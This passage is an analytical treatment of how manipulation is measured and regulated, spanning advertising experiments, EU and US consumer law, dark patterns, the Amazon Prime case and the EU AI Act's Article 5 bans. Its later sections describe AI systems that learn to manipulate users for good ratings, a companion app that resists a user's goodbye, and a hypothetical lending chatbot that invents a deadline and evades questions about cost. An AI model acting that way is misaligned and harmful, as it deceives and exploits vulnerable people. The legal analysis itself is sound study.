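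Advertising's influence is hard to measure because small effects are very difficult to detect. In the invented experiment, the shop had only slightly better than an even chance of a statistically significant result, even if the message raised the buying rate from 2.5% to 3%. To have an 80% chance, it would have needed about 17,000 people in each group.

Measuring how much people spend is harder still, because most people spend nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. If the standard deviation of individual spending is ten times the average, a study would need about 630,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in average spending.

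A failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that nobody was affected. An effect too small for most experiments to detect can still matter when a company reaches enough people. If a message raises the buying rate by half a percentage point among 100 million people, it produces 500,000 extra purchases. A large platform can detect such an effect in its own users, while an outside researcher with a few thousand volunteers usually can't. If regulators had to prove an effect before acting, they would often depend on data held by the company under investigation. (Consumer law avoids part of this problem by asking about likely effects.)

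### Why an effect is not enough

Suppose the shop's message was an accurate list of prices, and 50 people bought because they learned that the product was cheaper than they had thought. Now suppose the message falsely said that only one item was left, and 50 people bought in a hurry. The sales figures would be the same, so analyzing them could not show which message was manipulative, however large the experiment. An analyst would have to read each message and check whether it was true.

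Evidence that the sender wanted results doesn't establish manipulation either. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* points out that many kinds of influence aim to be effective, including kinds that nobody would call manipulation. An investigator also has to examine how the sender acted, which is why Google DeepMind's researchers measure both the tactics a model uses and how much people change.

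Even if a message contains a manipulative tactic and has an effect, the tactic may not have caused the effect. Suppose the shop's message combined a genuine discount with the false claim that only one item was left. The discount might have produced all 50 extra sales. To find out, the shop could send a third group of 10,000 people the discount without the false claim. If 290 of them bought, the best estimate would be that the discount accounted for 40 of the extra sales and the false claim for 10. But reliably detecting a difference of 10 sales per 10,000 people would take about 450,000 people per group.

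The right way to test a charge of manipulation is usually to compare the influence with an honest version of it, which can be hard to construct. Removing a false claim from an advertisement is easy, but removing the guilt from a mother's description of her lonely holiday might leave only an invitation to dinner, which isn't obviously an honest version of the same influence.

A person's choice alone also doesn't show that the influence affected it. The writer Sarah Skwire accused the economists Akerlof and Shiller of calling sales practices manipulative because customers made choices the two men thought irrational. She saw this as contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they are. Her accusation may be unfair, but the inference she objects to is a bad one. A customer who spends her rent money on cinnamon rolls may have chosen badly, but she might have bought them even if she hadn't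 smelled them first.

### The same choice for a worse reason

Suppose a woman intends to vote for a candidate because she likes his plans for schools. His campaign doesn't know this and sends her a false story that his opponent will close the local hospital. She stops thinking about schools and votes for him out of fear. She would have voted for him without the story, so an outcome test based on votes shows no effect.

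On Massimo Renzo's account, this can still be manipulation, because the campaign interfered with her efforts to respond to her reasons and got her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Susser and colleagues could agree, since the story secretly affected how she decided. The political theorist Robert Goodin would not, because he thinks a manipulator must cause someone to act against what her will would otherwise have been. In the summary of his article on politics, Noggle also describes manipulation as getting a person to do something she "was not initially inclined to do".

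Ordinary language allows both views. It would be false to say that the campaign manipulated her into voting for the candidate, because she was going to vote for him anyway. But it seems right to say that the campaign manipulated her. She would have good reason to complain if she found out, even though she wouldn't want to change her vote.

An evaluator could also ask people why they voted as they did. But people often misreport their reasons, and a good argument can change those reasons just as manipulation can. The evaluator would have to judge whether the new reason was worse than the old one, which raises the disputes about whose standard counts again.

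Asking what people would do if circumstances changed avoids some of this difficulty. If the candidate dropped his plans for schools, the woman who still cared about schools would reconsider her vote, while the woman who feared for her hospital might not. An experimenter could send the false story to one random group of his supporters and nothing to another, then ask both how they would vote if he dropped those plans. If more of those who had read the story stayed with him, the story would have changed what their support depended on, even if both groups had been equally likely to vote for him before.

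## Consumer law: likely distortion instead of proven distortion

Most consumer law requires only that a practice was likely to change people's decisions, because an authority that had to run an experiment on every suspicious advertisement would rarely finish a case while the advertisement was still running. This test lies between a conduct test and an outcome test, since an official looks at what the trader did and predicts how customers would respond, but doesn't have to find a customer who responded that way.

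### What the European directive prohibits

The EU's main law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers businesses' dealings with consumers before, during and after a sale. Its general clause prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence (roughly, the care and honesty people can expect from a trader in that field) and that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour or are likely to do so. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it "appreciably" impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU AI Act later borrowed this idea of material distortion.

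Like an outcome test, the definition refers to a decision the customer "would not otherwise have" made, but because the general clause includes the word "likely", nobody has to prove what a particular customer would have done. The definition also requires an impaired ability to decide. This requirement separates an accurate price list from a false claim that produces the same number of sales, because the price list changes what people buy without impairing their ability to decide.

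The directive has more specific rules for misleading and aggressive practices. A misleading practice contains false information or presents true information in a way that is likely to deceive, and in either case it must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to limit consumers' freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities have to consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, any obstacles to cancelling, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

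None of this requires concealment, so the directive can cover the kind of open pressure that the covertness thesis has trouble explaining. In a 2019 case, the phone company Orange Polska had couriers deliver contracts and wait while customers signed them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that waiting was not aggressive in itself. It could become so if, for example, the courier said a delay would mean worse terms, or that he might get a bad assessment from his employer if the customer didn't sign.

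An annex to the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so the authority only has to prove what the trader did. The original list had 31 entries, including falsely saying that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the customer. Another entry forbids traders to tell customers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless they buy. This is an open guilt trip, and the ban applies even if the claim is true and the customer is unmoved by it.

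The blacklist is easy to enforce, but it covers only tricks legislators already knew about. The rest of the directive is more flexible but leaves more room for dispute. The directive expressly allows puffery, so a café may claim to serve the best coffee in the world.

### What counts as a decision

The CJEU's *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) concerned a laptop that an Italian supermarket advertised at a promotional price in spring 2008. A customer who went to buy it during the promotion found that it wasn't available. He complained to the Italian competition authority, which fined the supermarket company and the firm that had organised the promotion.

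The dispute was partly about the translation of four words. The English text of the directive says that a misleading practice must contain false information or be likely to deceive, "and in either case" be likely to affect a decision. The Italian text could be read to mean that a likely effect on decisions was enough. The Court compared the other language versions, considered the directive's purpose and required both elements. A false statement that is unlikely to affect anyone's decision therefore doesn't count as a misleading practice.

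But the Court also made the second element much easier to establish by holding that a "transactional decision" includes any decision directly related to whether to buy, such as the decision to enter a shop. A customer who travels to the supermarket for a laptop has made a transactional decision even if they go home with nothing, so the supermarket could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had bought anything because of the leaflet.

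In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), the Court considered advertisements that misled mainly through what they emphasised. A Danish satellite company prominently advertised the monthly price of its television packages, but left out a further charge every six months or made it less conspicuous. If a package costs 100 kroner a month plus 390 kroner every six months, the real price is 165 kroner a month, but a viewer who notices only the monthly price will think it is 100.

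The Court held that splitting a price and highlighting one part is misleading if this is likely to make the average consumer think the offer is better than it is and to affect her decision. It left the Danish court to decide whether the advertisements did so. The company could not excuse a misleading claim by pointing out that a television commercial is short. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains that a trader can therefore give consumers all the required information and still mislead them by emphasising some of it disproportionately. Noggle would call the result misplaced attention, one of the faulty mental states he describes.

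### The average consumer and the vulnerable group

To predict an effect, an authority has to decide whose behaviour to predict. The directive normally uses the average consumer, a notional typical person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, with social, cultural and linguistic factors taken into account. According to a recital, this isn't a statistical test, and courts must use their own judgment about how this person would react.

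A practice that affects only people less careful than the average consumer isn't unfair under this standard. A message that influences two people in a hundred could therefore be lawful, however strongly it influences them. Under the directive, however, authorities judge a practice by the average member of a particular group if the trader directs it at that group. They do the same if the trader could have foreseen that the practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity.

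The outcome of a case can depend on how an authority defines the group. The beauty advertisement might have little effect on the average fourteen-year-old but a large one on the average fourteen-year-old who has just written that she hates her face. The directive lists age as a vulnerability but not insecurity. An authority could still argue that the platform directed the advertisement at insecure girls, since it selected them for their insecurity. On this argument, closer targeting makes a practice easier to condemn, if the authority can obtain the platform's records.

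Consumer lawyers have long complained that the law's "average consumer" is more rational than real people. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian court put this complaint to the CJEU. The bank Compass Banca had offered borrowers optional insurance when they signed for a loan. The insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan, but the Italian competition authority found that many customers saw the two as a single package. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority thought insufficient. In 2019 the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice, noting that people who ask for loans often need money quickly.

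The authority said the bank had exploited "framing". *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that this word usually refers to a cognitive bias, not to something a trader does. The CJEU accepted that biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions, but the possibility of a bias isn't enough. It must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts her behaviour in the particular circumstances. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, the Court also held that offering the loan and insurance together isn't always aggressive, and doesn't amount to pressure merely because it is likely to create a framing bias.

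Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious update. They think the threshold for proving distortion by a bias is rather high and expect national courts to interpret it differently. The judgment probably doesn't require an authority to run an experiment, because the Court still lets national courts decide how the average consumer would likely react. But an authority can no longer expect to win just by naming a well-known bias and observing that the trader's offer might trigger it. This seems sensible, since many biases that appear in one setting are weak or absent in another.

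*Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, proposes redefining the average consumer as potentially vulnerable whenever she is online. This would fit people whose weaknesses vary with the time of day and their mood. It would also make it harder to say what the average consumer can be expected to see through, which traders need to know when they design an honest advertisement.

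### American regulators and private lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses separate tests for deception and unfairness. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC presumes that a seller's express claims are material, since sellers are unlikely to pay to make claims that don't matter to customers. Like the European authorities, it doesn't have to prove that any customer's decision changed.

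But the American test takes more account of minorities. According to the policy statement, a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would find it hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 10 or 15% of buyers. The test would still leave out the two people in a hundred, unless the company had aimed the message at people like them, in which case the FTC would judge it from that group's perspective.

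The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness explains that consumers may be unable to avoid an injury because a sales technique prevents them from making their own decisions effectively. It mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cancer cures to seriously ill people.

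This test therefore gives more weight to harm than the European directive does. A trick that got people to buy something worth its price might distort their decisions without injuring them substantially. A company can also argue that its design helped more customers than it hurt, because the test weighs benefits against harm.

A customer who wants compensation often has to prove much more. In common-law countries, someone who sues a seller for deceit must generally show that she relied on a false statement, though it need not have been her only reason for acting. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors raised a loan from the public, saying it would expand the business when they really meant to pay pressing debts. An investor lent them money partly because of this statement and partly because he wrongly thought the loan was secured on the company's property.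 He admitted that he would not have lent the money without his own mistake, but the court let him recover damages because the directors' statement had also influenced him.

British regulations introduced in 2014 use a similar idea. They let a consumer undo a contract or get a discount if a misleading or aggressive practice was a significant factor in her decision. She has to show that the practice affected her, but not that it was the only factor.

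The law has a good reason to treat regulators and private claimants differently. A regulator who orders a company to change a website is protecting future customers, so it makes sense to consider how they are likely to respond. A court that makes a company pay one customer for her loss needs some reason to think that the company caused it. This requirement is fair to companies, but it leaves many victims unable to recover anything. Having to prove reliance also makes it difficult for customers to sue together, because they may have bought the same product for different reasons.

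### Rules against dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a subscription that is hard to cancel and a brightly coloured "accept" button beside a faint "decline". Legislators have recently written rules specifically for such designs, partly because so many of them persisted under the general rules.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that "otherwise" materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act doesn't define "manipulates", but the word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one way of distorting or impairing a decision. If so, showing that a platform manipulated users mainly requires showing that distortion or impairment. A recital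 adds that dark patterns may distort or impair decisions on purpose or in effect, so a platform can break the rule without intending to.

The European Commission used this article against the social network X in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million for several breaches of the Act. One breach concerned the blue tick, which X presented as a sign of a verified account although anyone could buy one and X didn't meaningfully check who the buyers were. The Commission could establish this breach from the way X sold the ticks, without measuring how many users had trusted an impostor.

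The article covers less than its wording suggests, because it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's guide *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* calls it "quite limited in scope" but suggests it could apply to platforms whose users are businesses.

California's definition sounds more like an outcome test. Its privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated "with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Permission obtained through such an interface isn't valid consent. Under the accompanying regulations, the company's intent is relevant but not decisive. If a company knows about an interface's effect and does nothing, the interface may be a dark pattern even if the company didn't intend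 that effect. The designers of the notification app would be in this position once they had received users' complaints.

California's privacy agency often doesn't need to measure a design's effect on users. Its regulations require symmetry in choice, which means that the path to the more private option can't be longer or harder than the path to the less private one. In March 2025 the carmaker Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to settle several claims by the agency. One claim was that visitors to Honda's website needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them.

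In 2024 the FTC tried to adopt a similar rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required step in making it. The agency could still sue individual companies.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for free delivery and other benefits. It alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their informed consent. According to the FTC, shoppers repeatedly saw offers of Prime while paying and often had trouble finding the option to buy without it, and some buttons that completed a purchase didn't make clear that they also started a subscription. The FTC also alleged that Amazon had deliberately made cancelling difficult, with a process that involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.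 Amazon employees called the process Iliad, after Homer's poem about the long Trojan War.

Besides the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC relied on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. This law requires a seller to disclose all the important terms before taking a customer's payment details, to get her express informed consent, and to give her a simple way to stop the charges. A seller that fails to meet any of these requirements breaks the law, even if all its subscribers are satisfied with the service.

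In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. The other main questions went to trial, but Amazon settled within days, so no jury decided whether the rest of the design had tricked anyone. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to simplify cancellation, and to replace the button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear one for declining Prime. Amazon and the executives the FTC had sued admitted no wrongdoing, and the company said it had always followed the law.

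Distributing the refunds meant guessing which customers the design had influenced. Amazon had to refund people automatically, up to $51 each, if they had signed up through one of the disputed pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. People who had used somewhat more could apply for a refund if they had subscribed unintentionally or tried and failed to cancel. Rarely using a service is decent evidence that someone never wanted it, but it doesn't distinguish people who were tricked by the page from people who chose Prime and forgot about it.

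### How well dark patterns work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In their first experiment, 1,963 Americans answered questions about privacy before seeing an offer for an identity theft protection plan that was free at first and then billed monthly. The researchers led them to believe that the offer was real. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, with the accept button marked as recommended and the alternative labelled "other options", so declining took extra steps. A third group had to get through more screens, including a confusingly worded question and information they couldn't skip until a timer ran out.

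The table gives the share of each group that accepted and the lowest chance that a person who accepted would have declined the neutral offer. The second figure comes from Tian and Pearl's formula for the probability of necessity. For the mild design, it is (25.8 − 11.3)/25.8, or 56%.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Lowest chance that the design moved someone who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | – |
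| Mild dark pattern | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 41.9% | 73% |

These effects are far larger than most effects of advertising, and large enough to matter in a private lawsuit. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. If a company's customers resembled these participants, a customer who signed up through the aggressive design could meet that standard with the experiment as her only evidence. A claimant who had seen the mild design would have a weaker case because, allowing for chance differences between the groups, that design may have caused slightly fewer than half of the sign-ups.

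Real customers may respond differently, however. The participants were taking a survey and didn't have to enter a card number, a step that might have made them stop and think. The aggressive design also led more people to abandon the survey, so those who remained may have been more compliant than those who left.

In a second experiment with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it harder to refuse were among the most effective. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 had little effect on how many people accepted, which is hard to explain if they were weighing what the plan was worth to them.

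Only the aggressive design in the first experiment provoked much anger. A company that uses aggressive designs may therefore lose goodwill, while one that uses mild designs can double its sign-ups and hear few complaints. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar pattern with companion apps, where the most effective reply to a user's goodbye hardly bothered people. Regulators who wait for complaints will probably miss the tactics that companies have most reason to use.

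Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design. Later research gives only limited support for singling out such groups. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (2025), by Amit Zac and colleagues, found in an experiment that dark patterns worked on every group studied, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. A 2022 study for the European Commission found that vulnerable consumers faced with dark patterns made choices at odds with their own preferences about 51% of the time, compared with 47% for average consumers.

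These results confirm that dark patterns can change choices, although neither study repeated the 2021 experiment exactly. They are also evidence against the view that mainly certain groups are vulnerable to such designs. If the average consumer falls for a dark pattern nearly as often as a vulnerable one does, an authority can use the directive's ordinary standard without arguing about which group the company had in mind.

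### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The proposal keeps the substance of the directive and adds rules on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. It would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and would start to apply twelve months after it enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the proposal's title a misnomer because the rules would also govern ordinary shops.

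The proposed Digital Fairness Act keeps the test of likely distortion. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit traders from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it adds "likely" and would apply to every trader with an online interface. For serious cross-border breaches, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

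A proposed EU blacklist would ban ten dark patterns regardless of their effect. It includes fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). It also includes false claims that a product is almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that existing law already prohibited many such designs but did little to stop them because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case.

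The Commission could add new digital practices to the blacklist without waiting for a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and want the same power over the rest of the list, because traders also invent new tricks offline. The power would make the blacklist less likely to become outdated, but it would also let the Commission ban practices outright without the full debate that new legislation receives.

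Under the proposal, continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues describe this as a clarification of existing law. It matters for companies that earn money from the time people spend on their services. A companion app that keeps a user chatting after she says goodbye may sell her nothing that evening, but it would still have affected a decision that the law covers. The ban on fake notifications might cover a notification that falsely hinted a friend was waiting, without any need to examine the user's decisions.

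Designs that encourage compulsive use without deceiving anyone, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, would be treated more mildly. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that people will face more tiresome controls like cookie banners, and that companies will cite the off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation. The experiments give some support to her second worry, since adding a few steps to refusal doubled the number of people who accepted. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* (2024) argues that the existing general clause should already prohibit the most engaging dark patterns, so it would matter whether the new off-switch rule narrowed that clause.

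The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. It would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to disability, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances instead of membership of a category. The change would help a widow in the week of the funeral. It is less likely to help someone who is tired or lonely late at night, because a court may decide that her circumstances aren't grave enough. Yet Domínguez de Olazábal says companies can now infer these states from people's behaviour and use them.

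## The EU AI Act: method, effect and harm together

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI systems, bans manipulation only if it causes serious harm or is reasonably likely to. By contrast, a trader can break EU consumer law with a trick that costs each customer only a few euros. The Act's two bans on manipulation are Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulative techniques used on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b), which covers AI systems that exploit the weaknesses of certain groups. Both have applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that supply or use AI systems, and they protect everybody, not only consumers.

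The Act leaves most of the terms in these bans undefined. The European Commission interprets them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and the CJEU ultimately decides what Article 5 means.

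The bans are broader than those the Commission first proposed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original text mentioned only subliminal techniques and applied only to systems intended to change people's behaviour. During the negotiations, legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects, financial harm, and people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

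### The conditions of the two bans

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour |
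| Decision | Causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Not mentioned separately |
| Harm | Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group | Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person or someone else |

An authority has to establish every condition in the relevant column. The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

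The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce that ability. *Prohibited practices*, an online overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confuses the two bans by giving the conditions of the first for both.

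### Techniques that people notice or nobody intended

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to register and messages masked by other sounds. They also include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Including misdirection stretches the word "subliminal" a good deal. If an AI system highlighted a monthly price to distract customers from a half-yearly charge, few people would call that subliminal, since both figures would be on the screen.

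The Act doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. Under Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, the first ban also covers techniques that people know about but "are not able to control or resist". An open guilt trip by a companion chatbot could therefore qualify. The European Commission adds that a chatbot or deepfake may break the ban even if a notice tells people that it is artificial. This is sensible, because such labels did little to reduce persuasion in most of the experiments.

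It is less clear how hard an influence must be to resist. If the law required influence to be irresistible, hardly any open tactic would qualify, because some people can resist nearly any tactic. The Commission refers to people who "may not be able" to resist, which suggests a lower standard but doesn't specify one.

The Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so, although the word seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate. On this reading, the manipulator can be the AI system itself. The Commission's examples are a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data and one that learned to get good ratings from people by manipulating them. The Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation that designers don't intend.

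A company has a defence if the manipulative behaviour was "merely incidental" and it took appropriate precautions against serious harm. The designers of the notification app would struggle to call its late-evening messages incidental, since the software kept sending them because they brought users back. By contrast, the Commission says that chatbots that state falsehoods by mistake may not count as deceptive, especially if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

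### Distortion that has not happened yet

Article 5(1)(a) includes the words "causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Read literally, this is an outcome test, so a company would not break the ban until somebody had taken such a decision. The words "reasonably likely" come later in the sentence and apply only to the harm.

The European Commission nevertheless says that the distortion need not have happened yet, as long as there is evidence that the system is likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so. The Commission takes this standard from consumer law. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, it would break the ban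 even if it intended none of this.

A company could challenge this interpretation in court. The consumer directive covers practices that are "likely" to distort behaviour, while the AI Act doesn't use that word when it describes distortion. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. The best argument for the interpretation is that Article 5 forbids companies to place such systems on the market, which they do before any customer has used them. That part of the ban would be nearly useless if an authority had to wait for customers to make bad decisions.

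Even if the Commission is right about this, "capable" is a much weaker standard than "likely", because almost any persuasive chatbot is capable of impairing somebody's judgment. A court that accepted the Commission's general approach would probably still want evidence that the distortion was likely.

An authority assessing distortion normally considers the average member of the group the system affects. But the Commission allows it to look at specific individuals if the average is hard to apply, for example because the system tailors its influence to each person. This helps authorities catch messages that influence only two people in a hundred, which an average consumer test tends to miss. It also makes the law less predictable for companies, since they can't test a system on every future user. A company can still argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm to a particular person.

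### How serious the harm must be

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A serious injury would be enough, but a bruise normally would not. Recital 29 adds that harm may accumulate over time. The harm can also fall on someone other than the user, as when a chatbot incites its user to attack another person.

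Article 5 allows manipulation that does no serious harm, even if the method is extreme. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may suffer some stress and discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh this. Article 5 would also allow an AI system to flash "buy popcorn" during a film, because popcorn does nobody serious harm, although EU media law bans this.

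The Commission is unclear about whether small harms to many people can together count as significant. It treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but also says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". If a chatbot tricks a million people out of €5 each, the total loss of €5 million seems to matter under the first remark but not under the second. The second seems closer to Recital 29, which refers to important effects on people's health or financial interests.

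The causal link also depends on what the provider could have foreseen. If a user becomes depressed because of private events the provider knew nothing about, the provider isn't responsible. But a provider that knows its chatbot encourages dependence can't claim that a lonely user's distress was unforeseeable.

### Age, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) protects people only if their vulnerability comes from their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Recital 29 gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. The European Commission says temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may count too. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may break Article 5(1)(a).

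The fourteen-year-old who saw the beauty advertisement is protected because of her age, not her insecurity. If she were twenty-four and equally insecure, an authority would have to rely on the first ban and show that the platform used a manipulative or deceptive technique. In either case it would also need to show serious harm, and buying one lipstick would not be enough. But the Commission lists body dissatisfaction and eating disorders among the harms that AI systems may cause when they exploit young users to keep them dependent on a service.

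Companies can't avoid the ban by selecting people through a proxy for poverty, such as a postcode that closely tracks it. Looser clues, such as the model of someone's phone or how often they travel, don't bring a system within the ban. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them either. But the Commission considers it exploitation if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to do them serious harm, and fails to correct it.

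### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence that gives people accurate and relevant information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. For example, a company may analyse customers' emotions to give them better support, as long as they know about it. But the company is manipulating them if it secretly reads their emotions to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

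The Commission also distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by who benefits, which is a poor test. It says that persuasion serves both sides' interests, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A seller who gives accurate reasons for choosing the more expensive of two good cars is persuading, even if the cheaper one would suit the buyer equally well. The stop-smoking chatbot uses a hidden method, but for its users' benefit.

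A language course may use subliminal techniques if it explains them and students freely choose to take part. Recital 29 similarly exempts psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards. It also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't harmful manipulation "in themselves". A particular advertisement is still prohibited if it meets all the conditions of a ban.

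According to the Commission, a practice that complies with data protection and consumer law is more likely to count as lawful persuasion. This is partly circular, because compliance with consumer law also depends on whether a practice distorts people's decisions. The criterion is still useful to companies, which often have lawyers who know those older laws well.

### A chatbot that sells costly loans

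Suppose a lender's software selects people who live in the poorest postcodes and are behind on their rent. A chatbot writes to them shortly before payday and offers each a loan of €1,000 at 10% interest a month. It falsely says the offer ends at midnight, and it changes the subject when anyone asks about the total cost. A borrower who can afford only the interest will pay €1,200 over a year and still owe €1,000.

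Before launching the chatbot, the lender tested it on 2,000 such people, randomly split into two equal groups. One group dealt with the chatbot, and the other received a plain offer stating the total cost of the same loan.

| | Chatbot | Plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| Took the loan | 100 | 40 |
| Fell into serious debt within a year | 30 | 5 |

Article 5(1)(b) fits this case best because the lender is using an AI system that exploits people's economic situation. The European Commission gives the very similar example of software that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. An address alone might not be enough, since a well-off person may live in a poor district, but the lender also looked for unpaid rent.

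The test is good evidence of material distortion. The chatbot produced 60 more loans than the plain offer, so at least 60 of its 100 borrowers would not have borrowed with the plain offer. Both groups could get the same loan on the same terms, so the difference comes from how the chatbot sold it.

The harm is significant too, because for someone who can't pay the rent, €1,200 in interest may mean losing her home. The causal link is at least plausible, since 25 more people fell into serious debt in the chatbot group. The harm was also foreseeable, because the lender's own test revealed it. Most people who used the chatbot never borrowed anything, but the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot suggests that serious harm to certain users is enough.

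The chatbot probably breaks Article 5(1)(a) as well. The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and the chatbot's avoidance of questions about the cost impairs borrowers' ability to make an informed decision. When both bans seem to apply, the Commission recommends using the one that matches the dominant feature of the case, which here is the selection of poor people. If the lender had sent the chatbot to everyone in the country, Article 5(1)(a) would be the better choice.

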